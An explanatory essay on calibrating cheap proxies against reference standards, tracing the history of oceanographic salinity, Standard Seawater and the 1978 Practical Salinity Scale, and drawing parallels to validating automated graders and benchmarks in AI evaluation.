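# Calibrating a cheap proxy against a reference standard: practical salinity, Standard Seawater and the grading of AI evaluations

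## What it means to calibrate a proxy

Salinity is the amount of dissolved material in seawater, most of it salt. Oceanographers use it, with temperature and pressure, to calculate the water's density, and they compare salinities measured decades apart in climate research. Absolute Salinity is the mass fraction, in grams of dissolved material per kilogram of seawater. Nobody routinely measures it directly, because that would mean analysing every relevant constituent of every sample. Seitz, Feistel and colleagues (2011), in *Metrological traceability of oceanographic salinity measurement results*, consider frequent measurements of this kind impossible in practice. But dissolved salts carry electric current, so saltier water conducts better, and a sensor can read the conductivity in seconds. Oceanographers keep these readings consistent by calibrating their instruments against bottled North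 Atlantic water, the Standard Seawater of the International Association for the Physical Sciences of the Ocean (IAPSO).

People who evaluate AI systems face a similar problem. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model gives sound answers to 5,000 long medical questions. At ten minutes an answer, physicians would need more than 800 hours to mark them. A second language model can mark them in minutes. The questions and their scoring rule form a benchmark. The program that marks the answers is an automated grader, or an "LLM judge" if it is a large language model. The answers that physicians have marked by hand form a human-labelled set, which the developer can use to check or correct the grader.

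Oceanographers and AI evaluators both replace a slow measurement with a fast one and must find out how well the fast one matches it. Oceanographers have had a common reference water for this since 1899, and nobody disputes the underlying quantity, the mass of salt. AI evaluators often have no undisputed quantity to measure against, since two competent physicians may disagree about whether an answer is sound. Because the word "calibration" covers several distinct ideas, it is hard to judge how much of the salinity system can still apply to AI evaluation.

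### The terms, with seawater as the example

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the standard vocabulary for metrology, the science of measurement. Its *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) defines the *measurand* as the quantity one intends to measure. That quantity has to be specified precisely. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, a perfect reading taken at 23 °C is too high because the rod has expanded. For seawater, the obvious measurand is the mass of dissolved material per kilogram.

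A *proxy* is an easier measurement used to infer the measurand. Conductivity can serve as a proxy for salinity because the salts in seawater occur in nearly constant proportions. When only the amount of water varies, any single property that responds to the salt determines the salinity, once temperature and pressure are known. Density, refractive index, or the amount of chloride and related ions, measured by titration with silver, would also work. Oceanographers chose conductivity because its sensors are stable and robust at sea.

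Converting a conductivity reading into a salinity requires a *reference material*, a substance that is uniform and stable enough for the purpose. A reference material used for calibration must also have an assigned value. For Standard Seawater, this value is the conductivity ratio K15, printed on each bottle's label. K15 is the conductivity of the bottled water divided by that of a defined potassium chloride solution, both at 15 °C and one atmosphere.

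*Calibration*, in the sense JCGM gives it, has two steps. One first establishes how an instrument's indications relate to known values, and then uses that relation to convert new indications into results. A salinometer, the laboratory instrument for salinity, measures the conductance of whatever water fills its cell, and that figure depends partly on the shape of the cell. Suppose the label on the bottle reads 0.99990, and at 15 °C the instrument shows 2.0000 for the bottled water and 1.9600 for a sample. The conductivity ratio of the sample is

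R = (1.9600 / 2.0000) × 0.99990 = 0.97990.

The cell affects both readings in the same way, so its effect cancels in the ratio, as do the units on the display. The 1978 salinity formula then converts this ratio into a Practical Salinity of about 34.2, which has no units.

*Traceability* is an unbroken, documented chain of such calibrations from a result back to a stated reference, with an uncertainty at each step. A probe lowered from a ship traces back to a salinometer, the salinometer to a bottle of Standard Seawater, and the bottle to the published definition of the 1978 scale. The top of the chain is a written procedure rather than a weighed quantity of salt. JCGM warns that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its intended use.

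Results are *comparable* if they trace back to the same reference, even if they are not close to each other or very good. The distance from the Earth to the Moon is comparable with that from Paris to London because both trace back to the metre. Likewise, salinities from two ships are comparable if both ships calibrate with Standard Seawater. If a third ship calibrates with a home-made salt solution, however carefully prepared, its salinities are not comparable with theirs until someone measures that solution against Standard Seawater.

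*Commutability* means that a reference material responds to a measurement method as real samples do. One way to check it is to run two methods on both the material and the samples. Titration and conductivity agree on Standard Seawater but not always on water from elsewhere, particularly where its composition is known to differ from the standard. North Pacific water, for example, is relatively rich in silicate, which adds mass but does not conduct electricity. A salinometer calibrated with Standard Seawater, which comes from the Atlantic, can therefore work perfectly and still underestimate the dissolved material in a Pacific sample.

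The last term is the *method-defined quantity*, which is defined only by the procedure for measuring it. Practical Salinity is an example. A value of 35 means that the sample conducts as well as the defined potassium chloride solution under the stated conditions, and weighing the salt could not prove that value wrong. Absolute Salinity, by contrast, is defined independently of how it is measured, so a measurement of it can be more or less accurate.

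### Uncertainty

A measured value is of little use for comparison without knowing how far off it might be. The *standard uncertainty* expresses this as a standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, about 68% of them fall within one standard uncertainty of the centre. For more confidence, one multiplies the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor to get the *expanded uncertainty*. The usual factor of two corresponds to about 95%.

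Seitz and colleagues cite an expanded uncertainty of 0.0022, with a coverage factor of two, for a Guildline Portasal salinometer at a Practical Salinity of 35. A reading of 35.0000 therefore represents a range from 34.9978 to 35.0022. If two such instruments have independent errors, the expanded uncertainty of the difference between their readings is √(0.0022² + 0.0022²), or about 0.0031. Readings of 35.000 and 35.002 are then compatible, meaning that they give no grounds for thinking the two waters differ, while readings of 35.000 and 35.005 do give such grounds.

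If two operators calibrate with the same bottle of Standard Seawater and its label is slightly wrong, the error shifts both readings together. It cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, so a smaller difference is meaningful than if the readings' errors were independent. Each reading still contains the full label error.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether two readings can be compared depends on their common reference. The salinity system is very good at making readings comparable, at least over a few years.

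Oceanographers can measure Practical Salinity with an uncertainty of 0.002, but they don't know the dissolved mass to within 0.002 grams per kilogram. Under the relation between chloride and salt that chemists established around 1900, the relative uncertainty of Absolute Salinity is about 0.5%, or about 0.17 grams in 35. Later chemical analyses reduced this uncertainty, but according to Seitz and colleagues it is still roughly ten times that of a Practical Salinity reading. Oceanographers can therefore detect changes in salinity much smaller than their uncertainty about the total amount of salt.

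The measurand may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Much of the interest in salinity comes from its effect on density, and for most studies of how the ocean moves, a good value for density matters more than a good value for dissolved mass. Even an exact figure in grams per kilogram would not give many users the quantity they need.

The same distinctions apply to the medical benchmark. If every developer uses the same grader with the same instructions, their scores are comparable, even if the grader gives undeserved credit for length. If the grader's marks match those the physicians would have given, the scores are also accurate. But even accurate scores are a poor measure of how well a model answers patients if the questions bear little resemblance to what patients ask.

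A missing ground truth does not by itself put AI evaluation outside metrology, because metrology does not always require a single, knowable true value. JCGM describes one approach in which the true value is unique but unknowable, and another in which a whole set of true values fits the definition, because no definition is ever complete. Other approaches do without the concept and rely only on whether results are compatible with each other. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote between April and July 2026, defines accuracy and trueness in terms of reference values, with true values as a special case. Without a ground truth, someone still has to choose the reference values and defend the choice.

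The draft also has a new chapter on nominal properties, such as colour or blood group, which have no magnitude. A grader's verdict of "sound" or "unsound" is a nominal property. Under the 2012 edition, such properties are not measured, though the number of sound answers is a quantity. The new chapter gives parallel terms for the "examination" of nominal properties, including terms for standards, calibration and traceability. These terms fit the work of an automated grader rather better than the older ones.

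### AI test sets as measuring instruments

This way of thinking has been proposed for AI evaluation since at least 2019, when *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) argued that a test set built from human judgements is a measuring instrument, and that researchers should report its characteristics as an engineer would report those of a micrometer. Researchers commonly compared two systems on such a set without asking whether it could detect a difference as small as the one they found.

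Welty and colleagues used the example of WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. A system's score is the rank correlation between its similarity values and the average human ratings, where 1 means an identical order. The raters disagreed widely, with an average standard deviation of 1.7 points per pair. Four published systems had scored 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841. When Welty and colleagues correlated each system with the raters one at a time, the results varied so much from rater to rater that no two systems differed significantly. They concluded that WS353 could not distinguish between the four systems.

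That conclusion is probably too strong. The published statistics are consistent with a test that treats each system's raters as a separate group, although the same people's ratings were used to score all four systems. A rater with unusual opinions lowers all four scores together, much as a wrong label on a bottle shifts the readings of two salinometers together, and a paired comparison would have removed most of that variation. The order of the systems also stayed the same in two new sets of ratings. But the top two changed places when the team scored the systems by the distances between word pairs instead of by rank.

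The new ratings had a larger effect on the scores themselves. The best system's score fell from 0.841 to 0.748 on one new set and to 0.670 on the other, which is lower than the worst system's original score. Some of the change probably came from the passage of time. The average similarity rating for "Arafat" and "peace", for example, dropped from 6.73 to 1.19. Scores from different versions of WS353 are therefore not comparable, even though the word pairs are the same. Collecting new ratings is like opening a new batch of reference water with no value on its label.

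Welty and colleagues accept that word similarity has no knowable true value, and they reject treating the average rating as one. They propose instead to assess validity, the extent to which a score represents what its users intend it to represent. They take that idea from psychometrics, the study of mental tests, because they found it better developed there than in metrology. This limits what the salinity system can teach AI evaluation, because its tools help most with making measurements comparable and least with choosing what to measure. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) has since taken up the general programme, calling for a shared field of "model metrology" and arguing that good work on evaluation in areas such as machine translation reaches other areas only haphazardly.

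A more awkward problem arises when the instrument is itself a trained model, as an automated grader usually is. The usual check is to see how well it predicts known answers. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that this cannot show what the model measures, because many different models may predict equally well. The missing property is what she terms measurement stability. Take any two models, m₁ and m₂, that the same training and validation procedure would accept. The measurement is stable if

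m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity itself keeps its meaning.

For her demonstration, she trained two simple linear models on air-quality records to infer temperature from partly different sets of sensors, then tested both on a later period. Their average errors were similar, and both models degraded at about the same rate when she added noise to the inputs. They were also about equally well calibrated in the separate machine-learning sense that a model's stated confidence should match how often it is right. Yet the gap between their outputs changed systematically with the temperature. Two thermometers whose readings differed in this way would not be interchangeable, even if their average errors were similar.

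This example uses one dataset and two models, with sensors that Žliobaitė picked to make the point, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. Even if the two models had agreed, they could have shared a bias. The same arithmetic applies to graders. Two programs that each match the physicians' verdict on 90% of answers can disagree with each other on as many as 20%. If one scores long answers too highly and the other does the same for cautious answers, they may rank the same AI systems differently despite matching the physicians equally often on the human-labelled set. An ordinary thermometer can show how far off each temperature model is, but the developer has no equivalent check on the graders where the physicians themselves disagree.

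## How conductivity became the definition of salinity

Nineteenth-century chemists had no reliable check on a salinity reading either, although they agreed that they wanted to know the mass of salt. *The Practical Salinity Scale 1978 and Its Antecedents* (Lewis, 1980) explains why they could not find it reliably by evaporating the water and weighing what remained. Some dissolved material escaped as vapour during drying, and the thick residue took up moisture from the air, which made it very hard to weigh. Full chemical analysis took too long, so oceanographers replaced the mass of salt, in stages, with quantities they could measure better, and in 1978 they adopted a definition based on electrical conductivity alone.

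### Chloride in place of salt

The first substitute was chloride. In 1819 the chemist Marcet concluded that seawater contains the same ingredients everywhere, in nearly the same proportions. Chloride was the easiest of these to measure accurately, so it could stand for the rest. Silver nitrate turns dissolved chloride into a white solid. A chemist can add it drop by drop until no chloride is left, then calculate the original amount from the silver used. In 1865 the Danish chemist Forchhammer, who introduced the term "salinity", added up separately measured constituents and found that the total was 1.812 times the chloride.

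Others found other factors. By the end of the century, according to Culkin and Smed (1979), in *The history of standard seawater*, the values in use ran from 1.806 to 1.829. For water with 19.374 grams of chloride per kilogram, the lowest factor gives a salinity of 34.99 grams per kilogram and the highest gives 35.44. At a conference in Stockholm in 1899, the Danish hydrographer Martin Knudsen put the usual error of a salinity determination at 0.10 to 0.15‰ (parts per thousand, or grams per kilogram). Some Atlantic waters differed from one another by only 0.10 to 0.25‰. Knudsen proposed a common standard water for all titrations, and the conference asked him to revise the tables that oceanographers used for converting between chloride, salinity and density. (Lewis dates Knudsen's commission to 1889, which must be a slip for 1899.)

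Knudsen and his colleagues Forch and Sørensen first needed a salinity they could measure by weighing. They treated seawater with hydrochloric acid, evaporated it, and dried the residue at 480 °C until its weight stopped changing. In 1902 they defined salinity as the mass of solid obtained from a kilogram of seawater once all the carbonate had become oxide, chlorine had replaced the bromine and iodine, and the organic matter had oxidised. These changes gave a stable weight, but they also made the residue lighter than the dissolved salt, because turning carbonate into oxide drives off carbon dioxide and chlorine is lighter than the bromine it replaces.

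It was still too difficult to carry out on a ship. For everyday use the group turned to *chlorinity*, roughly the mass of chlorine equivalent to all the chloride and bromide in a kilogram of seawater, which a silver titration could supply. From nine samples on which they had determined both quantities, they derived the formula

S = 0.03 + 1.805 Cl,

with salinity S and chlorinity Cl both in parts per thousand. Oceanographers used it for the next 65 years. Wooster, Lee and Dietrich (1969), in *Redefinition of Salinity*, call the dry residue the "procedural" definition of salinity and the formula the "working" one. The working definition produced the data.

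The constant 0.03 makes the formula give inconsistent results when a sample is diluted. Water with a chlorinity of 19.374 has a salinity of 35.000 by the formula. Mixing it with an equal mass of pure water halves the chlorinity to 9.687, for which the formula gives a salinity of 17.515. But the mixture has half as much salt per kilogram, so its salinity should be 17.500. Even for pure water, which contains no chloride, the formula gives 0.03 grams of salt per kilogram. Chlorinity and salinity should both be *conservative*, meaning that they change in simple proportion when pure water is added, but the formula makes this impossible.

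The constant came from the low-salinity samples, which Knudsen's group had taken from the Baltic, where rivers bring in salts with relatively little chloride. The formula therefore describes ocean water mixing with Baltic rivers fairly well, but describes ocean water mixing with rain poorly. Later workers fitted different constants for other enclosed seas, and found that even within the Baltic the constant varied with place and time.

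Chlorinity had a different weakness, because its values depended on a sample of potassium chloride that Sørensen had prepared and on the atomic weights accepted in 1900. Under a strict reading of the definition, the scale would have shifted whenever chemists revised those weights. Jacobsen and Knudsen removed the problem in 1940 by defining the chlorinity of a sample as 0.3285234 times the grams of pure silver needed to precipitate the halogens in a kilogram of it. They based the constant on a new reference water, which had a chlorinity of 19.3810‰ by comparison with the older standards. A chemist in Munich found that a kilogram of this water required 58.99428 grams of silver, and dividing 19.3810 by 58.99428 gives the constant. From then on, chlorinity was defined by a reaction with silver, and the constant served only to keep new values in line with old ones, a device that the 1978 salinity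 scale also uses.

### Conductivity against density

Oceanographers had estimated salinity from conductivity since about 1930, but precise instruments required modern electronics. Between 1955 and 1959, two American institutions and Britain's National Institute of Oceanography built salinometers whose results had a standard deviation of about 0.005‰. The salinities they measured did not agree well enough with those from titration, and in 1962 an international panel, later called the Joint Panel on Oceanographic Tables and Standards, met to find out why.

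Taken by itself, such a disagreement looks like a fault in the new instrument, because titration was the established reference. Roland Cox and his colleagues at the British institute measured the density of many samples as well as their chlorinity and conductivity, and compared all three. Among waters of the same density, chlorinity varied by up to 0.03‰ (roughly 0.054‰ in salinity), while conductivity varied by the equivalent of only about 0.004‰ in chlorinity (roughly 0.007‰ in salinity).

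Conductivity thus predicted density about seven times better than chlorinity, the reference against which people had been checking it. Lewis calls predicting density the most important reason for measuring salinity. Conductivity does better because every ion in the water carries current, whereas silver reacts only with chloride and its close relatives. If one salt partly replaces another, the density may change while the chlorinity stays the same, but the conductivity will usually reflect at least part of the change.

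The panel considered dropping salinity from oceanography altogether. It decided against this because of the historical record, and because biochemists and others had a real use for the idea of salt content and no need of the last decimal places. It settled on a compromise instead. A new relation without a constant term,

S = 1.80655 Cl,

gave the same value as Knudsen's formula at 35‰ and differed from it by only 0.0026‰ at 32 and 38‰. Cox's group then used this relation to turn the chlorinities of 135 natural samples into salinities, and fitted a polynomial that gave salinity as a function of the conductivity ratio at 15 °C. Wooster and colleagues, writing for the international bodies concerned, recommended the polynomial as the new definition of salinity.

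Oceanographers could now calculate salinity from either chlorinity or conductivity, but the two results agreed only for water of average composition. Below 2,000 metres, salinity calculated from chlorinity was about 0.003‰ lower on average. According to a textbook chapter on MIT OpenCourseWare, the chemist Frank Millero objected that the polynomial merely gave chlorinity as a function of conductivity and was not a new definition of salinity.

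### Competing equations in the 1970s

The tables the panel published in 1966 went no lower than 10 °C, which suited a laboratory salinometer. But instrument makers were starting to sell probes that measured conductivity in the sea, and most of the readings came from water well below that temperature. To convert these readings to salinity, oceanographers used measurements that Brown and Allentoft had made for the US Navy between 0 and 30 °C.

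The two sets of measurements did not agree, because the investigators had made their samples differently. Cox's group wanted to represent average seawater, so it used natural waters, from the Baltic for low salinities and from the Mediterranean and Red Sea for high ones. The proportions of the salts therefore changed with the salinity. Brown and Allentoft assigned a salinity of 35‰ to any water that conducted as well as the standard water from Copenhagen, then diluted or evaporated it by weight, which kept the proportions fixed. Even with perfect instruments, the two groups would have got different curves. Later measurements differed from Brown and Allentoft's by the equivalent of 0.0085‰ at 0 °C, which Lewis attributes to experimental error on their side.

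A research ship typically needed both sets. Its scientists recorded conductivity at depth with the probe, collected bottled samples alongside it, and later analysed the samples on a salinometer to calibrate the probe. The official tables applied to the bottled samples but not to the probe readings. Various groups published equations that joined the two data sets, in what Lewis calls "forced marriages", but even the best gave different salinities for identical readings. The differences reached 0.005‰ in the open ocean and 0.02‰ in coastal waters.

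These numbers are small, but so are the differences between ocean waters. According to LibreTexts' *Definition of Salinity*, most of the ocean's water has a salinity between 34.60 and 34.80‰, and the deep North Pacific varies by only about 0.02‰. A discrepancy of 0.005‰ is about a quarter of that variation, so two institutes could have taken the same reading from the same water and reported salinities that seemed to show a real difference in the water.

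Standard Seawater added to the confusion because its makers certified each batch for chlorinity, while most people now used it to calibrate salinometers, setting them to the conductivity that the chlorinity implied. Culkin and Smed report tests of more than twenty batches made between 1962 and 1975. Four had too high a conductivity, by the equivalent of 0.004 to 0.007‰ in salinity. Bacteria had contaminated at least one batch, and may have raised its conductivity by turning organic matter into carbon dioxide. The chlorinity on the labels could still have been correct, but most users no longer measured chlorinity.

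### The 1978 definition

Lewis and his colleague Perkin reviewed the problem for the Joint Panel and concluded that it had no unique solution. They proposed three requirements for a useful definition. Any major laboratory had to be able to reproduce it, whatever salts the local water contained. Salinity had to be conservative. It also had to let oceanographers calculate density differences within a given body of water to acceptable limits. A definition could meet all three requirements without making salinity equal to the mass of salt.

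Cox had hoped to make the scale independent of any particular store of water by labelling Standard Seawater with its absolute conductivity. Measuring absolute conductivity requires knowing the exact dimensions of the measuring cell, and in 1980 only one institute had an accurate enough instrument, which it had built by hand. Lewis points out that nobody needs to know the conductivity of the standard, as long as it is always the same. A pure potassium chloride solution of fixed strength meets that condition, and any well-equipped laboratory can prepare one by weighing.

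Unesco's *Background papers and supporting data on the Practical Salinity Scale 1978* (1981) contains the official text. The reference solution has 32.4356 grams of potassium chloride in each kilogram of solution. With K15 as the sample's conductivity ratio to this solution, at 15 °C and one standard atmosphere, Practical Salinity is

S = 0.0080 − 0.1692 K15^(1/2) + 25.3851 K15 + 14.0941 K15^(3/2) − 7.0261 K15² + 2.7081 K15^(5/2),

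for values of S from 2 to 42. The following table works out the formula for a sample that conducts exactly as well as the reference solution, and for one with a slightly lower ratio of 0.99984.

| Term | K15 = 1 | K15 = 0.99984 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0080 | 0.00800 |
| K15^(1/2) | −0.1692 | −0.16919 |
| K15 | 25.3851 | 25.38104 |
| K15^(3/2) | 14.0941 | 14.09072 |
| K15² | −7.0261 | −7.02385 |
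| K15^(5/2) | 2.7081 | 2.70702 |
| Practical Salinity | 35.0000 | 34.9937 |

When K15 is 1, all its powers are 1, so the salinity is the sum of the coefficients, which is exactly 35. The second sample has a salinity of about 34.994.

Differentiating the formula shows how sensitive salinity is to the ratio. At K15 = 1,

dS/dK15 = −0.0846 + 25.3851 + 21.1412 − 14.0522 + 6.7703 ≈ 39.16.

A change of 0.00001 in K15 therefore changes the salinity by about 0.0004. That is less than a fifth of the expanded uncertainty of a good salinometer, so five decimal places in K15 are enough for practical purposes.

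The coefficients come from experiments in Ottawa and Paris. Both laboratories diluted Standard Seawater with distilled water by weight and measured how the conductivity ratio fell. A sample with half the original salt per kilogram was defined as having half the salinity, which meets the requirement that salinity be conservative. For salinities above 35 they had to evaporate water, and some salt might have escaped with it. They therefore measured the concentrated sample's conductivity ratio first, then diluted the sample with a known weight of water to below 35, read its new salinity from the curve they had already established, and calculated the salinity before dilution.

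Perkin and Lewis, who took no part in the measurements, fitted the polynomial to the combined results. At 15 °C the data points typically deviated from the curve by about 0.0005 in salinity. Perkin and Lewis included a constant term, 0.0080, to improve the fit at low salinities. This does not bring back the flaw in Knudsen's equation, because conductivity and salinity are not proportional anyway, and the formula would give pure water a nonzero salinity only if someone applied it below its lower limit, a salinity of 2.

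The same equations also cover probes in the sea, which removed the need to join incompatible data sets. Suppose a probe at 20 °C and 200 bars shows 1.2 times the conductivity that water of salinity 35 has at the surface at 15 °C. The pressure raises conductivity by a factor of 1.01694, and the higher temperature raises it by a factor of 1.11649. Dividing 1.2 by both leaves 1.05689, the ratio due to salt alone, and the salinity formula, with its small temperature correction, then gives a salinity of 37.2456. Unesco prints this case so that users can check their programs.

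The international bodies behind the Joint Panel endorsed the scale between October 1979 and June 1981 and required its use for all values published from 1 January 1982.

### Three laboratories and one solution

The panel needed the figure of 32.4356 grams so that water with a salinity of 35‰ on the old scale would have a salinity of 35 on the new one. To get it, the panel had to find the potassium chloride solution that conducts exactly as well as North Atlantic water with a chlorinity of 19.374‰. Three laboratories looked for this solution independently.

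Culkin and Smith, at Wormley in England, measured absolute conductivity in a quartz cell with a movable electrode. They fitted one line to the results for eleven batches of Standard Seawater and another to those for seventeen potassium chloride solutions, then found the potassium chloride concentration at which the conductivities matched. Dauphinee and colleagues, in Ottawa, passed seawater and potassium chloride solutions in turn through the same cells and worked only with ratios. Poisson, in Paris, measured the electrical resistance of a batch of Standard Seawater in a glass cell, corrected the result to a salinity of exactly 35, and searched for the potassium chloride solution with the same resistance.

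Wormley obtained 32.4352 grams per kilogram, Ottawa 32.4356 and Paris 32.4358. The spread is equivalent to about 0.0007 in salinity. Dauphinee's introduction to the collected papers gives 32.4353 for Wormley, which reduces the spread to 0.0006. The panel adopted the rounded average, which happened to be the Ottawa value.

Such close agreement took some effort because drying the salt was again a problem. The Ottawa group at first dried its potassium chloride at up to 150 °C and could not get consistent results. Water left in the crystals was weighed as salt, so the solutions were up to 0.0065 grams per kilogram weaker than calculated. That is equivalent to almost 0.008 in salinity, more than the disagreement between the competing equations in the open ocean. Heating the salt above 250 °C or melting it solved the problem.

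The three results were not fully independent. All the laboratories bought the same grade of potassium chloride from the same manufacturer, and all relied on Wormley's Standard Seawater and its certified chlorinity. A shared error in either would not show up in the comparison, but it would do limited harm. The panel made 32.4356 part of the definition, so the number has no uncertainty. If the panel had chosen the Wormley value instead, all later salinities would have shifted together by about 0.0005, and differences between them would have been practically unaffected. The laboratories' accuracy matters only for how well new data match old data.

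### What the definition gained and gave up

Any laboratory can now reproduce the scale from a written recipe, using a balance, pure water and potassium chloride it can buy. Laboratories still use bottled seawater for daily calibration, because the temperature compensation in most salinometers suits seawater better than potassium chloride. But the bottled seawater is a secondary standard, so laboratories could still reproduce the scale if every bottle were lost. That was not true when salinity depended on comparisons with one man's stock of water in Copenhagen.

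Lewis and Perkin compared the new scale with six equations in common use and found that much of the archived salinity data between 33 and 37 would change by no more than 0.01. Salinities from titration cannot be converted exactly because chlorinity and conductivity do not always vary together, but Lewis and Perkin offer a procedure whose errors should normally stay below 0.03.

Defined this way, salinity is no longer a direct measure of grams of salt. All waters with the same conductivity ratio have the same Practical Salinity, even if one holds more dissolved material than another. Chlorinity is now an independent property of the water.

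Practical Salinity is therefore a method-defined quantity, but a reading can still be wrong. The definition applies at 15 °C, whereas laboratories often run their salinometers at other temperatures and correct the result with a formula derived from Standard Seawater. If a sample's salts differ from those in Standard Seawater, its conductivity may respond to temperature a little differently, and Unesco warns that two salinometers at widely different temperatures may then give measurably different values for it. At least one of those values must be wrong, because the definition gives the sample only one Practical Salinity.

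Under the requirement about density, Lewis and Perkin were prepared to accept some error in the density itself. Water from outside the North Atlantic can have a different density from North Atlantic water of the same Practical Salinity. For Baltic water the discrepancy is about 0.035 kilograms per cubic metre. Lewis and Perkin found that the discrepancy for a given source stays nearly constant over a wide range of salinity and temperature, so it cancels when one subtracts the densities of two samples from the same source. Lewis expected that oceanographers would rarely need the density itself, and that when they did, they could look up a correction for the region in a table.

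## From the certified bottle to ships and drifting floats

The 1978 scale is defined relative to a potassium chloride solution that hardly any oceanographer prepares. Ships carry bottles of Standard Seawater instead, and drifting floats carry no reference. Each calibration linking the solution to a measurement at sea adds uncertainty. The label on a new bottle is accurate to about 0.0004 in salinity, while a float's salinity is accurate to about 0.01 even after experts have adjusted it.

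### Making a batch

Ocean Scientific International Ltd. (OSIL), a British company, makes Standard Seawater and sells it by the bottle. *IAPSO Standard Seawater* (Bacon, Culkin and colleagues, 2007) described the process and worked out its uncertainty, which nobody had published in the century since Knudsen introduced Standard Seawater.

Ships collect surface water from the north-east Atlantic, well away from land, and deliver it unfiltered in 1,000-litre containers. OSIL passes it through fine filters and ultraviolet light into a 5,000-litre tank. The water then circulates through more filters for at least 30 days, with occasional ultraviolet treatment against bacteria, while staff add deionised water to bring the salinity to between 34.99 and 35.00. They then seal the water in 230-millilitre glass bottles and set aside one in every 130 for calibration.

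To print K15 on the label, OSIL has to compare the water with a solution of exactly 32.4356 grams of potassium chloride per kilogram. Nobody can prepare that solution exactly. A flask holds about 9 grams of salt and 270 grams of water, so matching the last decimal place would mean adding the right amount of water to within a milligram, and a drop weighs about 50 milligrams. Weighing a finished solution that accurately is much easier. OSIL therefore makes four or five solutions with concentrations between 32.2 and 32.6 grams per kilogram, weighs each one carefully and measures its conductivity. It then fits a straight line to the results to find the conductivity at 32.4356 grams per kilogram.

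The salt first has to be dried, which had caused trouble for the Ottawa laboratory in the 1970s. OSIL melts it at 850 °C, pours it onto a steel plate, breaks up the lumps and stores them under vacuum. The weighings also need a correction for the buoyancy of air, which supports the solution more than it does the dense metal weights used to calibrate the balance. Without this correction, the calculated concentration would be wrong by about 0.06%, or roughly 0.02 in salinity.

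Temperature requires a larger correction. OSIL usually measures both liquids at 21 °C, although K15 is defined at 15 °C. Temperature makes almost no difference when the scale compares seawater with other seawater at the same temperature, but potassium chloride's conductivity rises more slowly than seawater's as the liquids warm. A potassium chloride solution that conducts exactly as well as seawater of salinity 35 at 15 °C conducts about 0.85% less than that seawater at 21 °C, equivalent to about 0.33 in salinity. OSIL corrects for this with a formula that Dauphinee's group in Ottawa published in 1980.

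### Why a shared bias cancels

OSIL measures both liquids on a salinometer, and even a good salinometer may read slightly high or low. Let R be the true value for the new seawater on the instrument's scale, and Z the true value for the potassium chloride solution. The instrument adds a bias β and a random error ε to each:

Rₘ = R + β_R ± ε_R

Zₘ = Z + β_Z ± ε_Z

The errors are around 0.00001, and R and Z are both very close to 1. Dividing one reading by the other therefore gives, to a very good approximation,

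K15 = Rₘ / Zₘ ≈ (R / Z)(1 + β_R − β_Z ± ε_R ± ε_Z).

If the two biases are equal, they cancel. The random errors remain, and their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose the true values are 0.99980 for the seawater and 1.00000 for the potassium chloride, and the salinometer reads 0.00003 too high on both. The calculated ratio is 0.99983 / 1.00003, which is still 0.99980 to seven decimal places. But if the instrument drifts between the two measurements, so that its bias on the seawater is only 0.00001, the ratio is 0.99978. That error corresponds to about 0.0008 in salinity, twice the uncertainty of the label.

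OSIL's records show the effect in batch P142, which two operators calibrated about two weeks apart in 2001. They obtained 0.999998 and 0.999979 for the potassium chloride, and 0.999910 and 0.999896 for the seawater. The ratios of seawater to potassium chloride are 0.999912 and 0.999917, which agree better than either pair of readings does.

The bias cancels only if the operator uses the same salinometer for both liquids and it stays stable throughout. OSIL checks the salinometer against other batches of Standard Seawater, monitors the temperature of its water bath, and abandons the calibration if anything shifts significantly. The error must also affect both liquids equally, which an error in the bath temperature does not. If the bath is 0.001 °C warmer than the thermometer shows, the potassium chloride reading shifts by 1.4 parts per million relative to the seawater. Errors in the potassium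 chloride solution, such as those from impure salt, affect only the denominator of the ratio, so they do not cancel.

### The 2007 uncertainty budget

Bacon and colleagues estimated each remaining error as a standard uncertainty, first for a single potassium chloride solution and then for the K15 of a whole batch.

| Stage | Source of uncertainty | Parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| One potassium chloride solution | Salinometer reading | 2.9 |
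| | Carbon dioxide in the water | 2.3 |
| | Weighing, including air buoyancy | 1.6 |
| | Impurities in the salt | 1.5 |
| | Combined | 4.3 |
| K15 of the batch | Potassium chloride value from the fitted line | 4.0 |
| | Seawater readings | 2.0 |
| | Conversion of potassium chloride to 15 °C | 1.4 |
| | Combined | 4.7 |

Doubling 4.7 gives an expanded uncertainty of 9.4 parts per million, which rounds to 0.00001 in K15. The figure of 0.0004 in salinity comes from this.

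The carbon dioxide entry is the least certain. Pure water hardly conducts, but carbon dioxide from the air dissolves in it and forms ions, which add about 23 parts per million to the conductivity of the solution. Bacon and colleagues assumed that this contribution varies by 10%. They could test the total for a single solution, because the measured solutions should scatter around the fitted line by about that much. Over 21 fitted lines the scatter was 6.8 parts per million, against the 4.3 they had predicted. If the carbon dioxide varies by 20%, the prediction rises to 5.9, which fits better. The final budget does not depend on this guess, because they based the 4.0 for the fitted line on the observed scatter. (They left out a twenty-second line with unusually large scatter, though its average agreed with two other calibrations of the same batch.)

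Impurities could have been a more serious problem. Nitrate and other contaminants, if present at the manufacturer's limits for the salt, might have biased the result by 13 parts per million, more than the whole expanded uncertainty. The team measured the nitrate in one solution and found far less than the limit, which reduced the largest possible bias to 2.7 parts per million. One solution is weak evidence about every lot of salt, but OSIL calibrates each batch two or three times with fresh solutions, and across eight batches and at least three lots of salt, no result differed from its batch average by more than 0.00001.

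The bottles within a batch are also alike. For each batch, two or three operators measured 11 or 12 bottles and found no more variation than the salinometer would produce. Three of the four authors worked for OSIL, so the budget is largely the manufacturer's assessment of its own product. The budget also describes new water, and laboratories disagree about how well the bottles keep their certified value in storage.

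### From the salinometer to the lowered probe

On ship or ashore, an operator calibrates a salinometer with a bottle from the batch and then measures samples with it. Seitz and colleagues put the uncertainty of the measured salinities at about 0.002, five times the uncertainty stated on the label. They also point out that Guildline, which makes the standard instrument, specifies an accuracy "better than" 0.002 over 24 hours without saying whether this is a standard or an expanded uncertainty, which differ by a factor of two.

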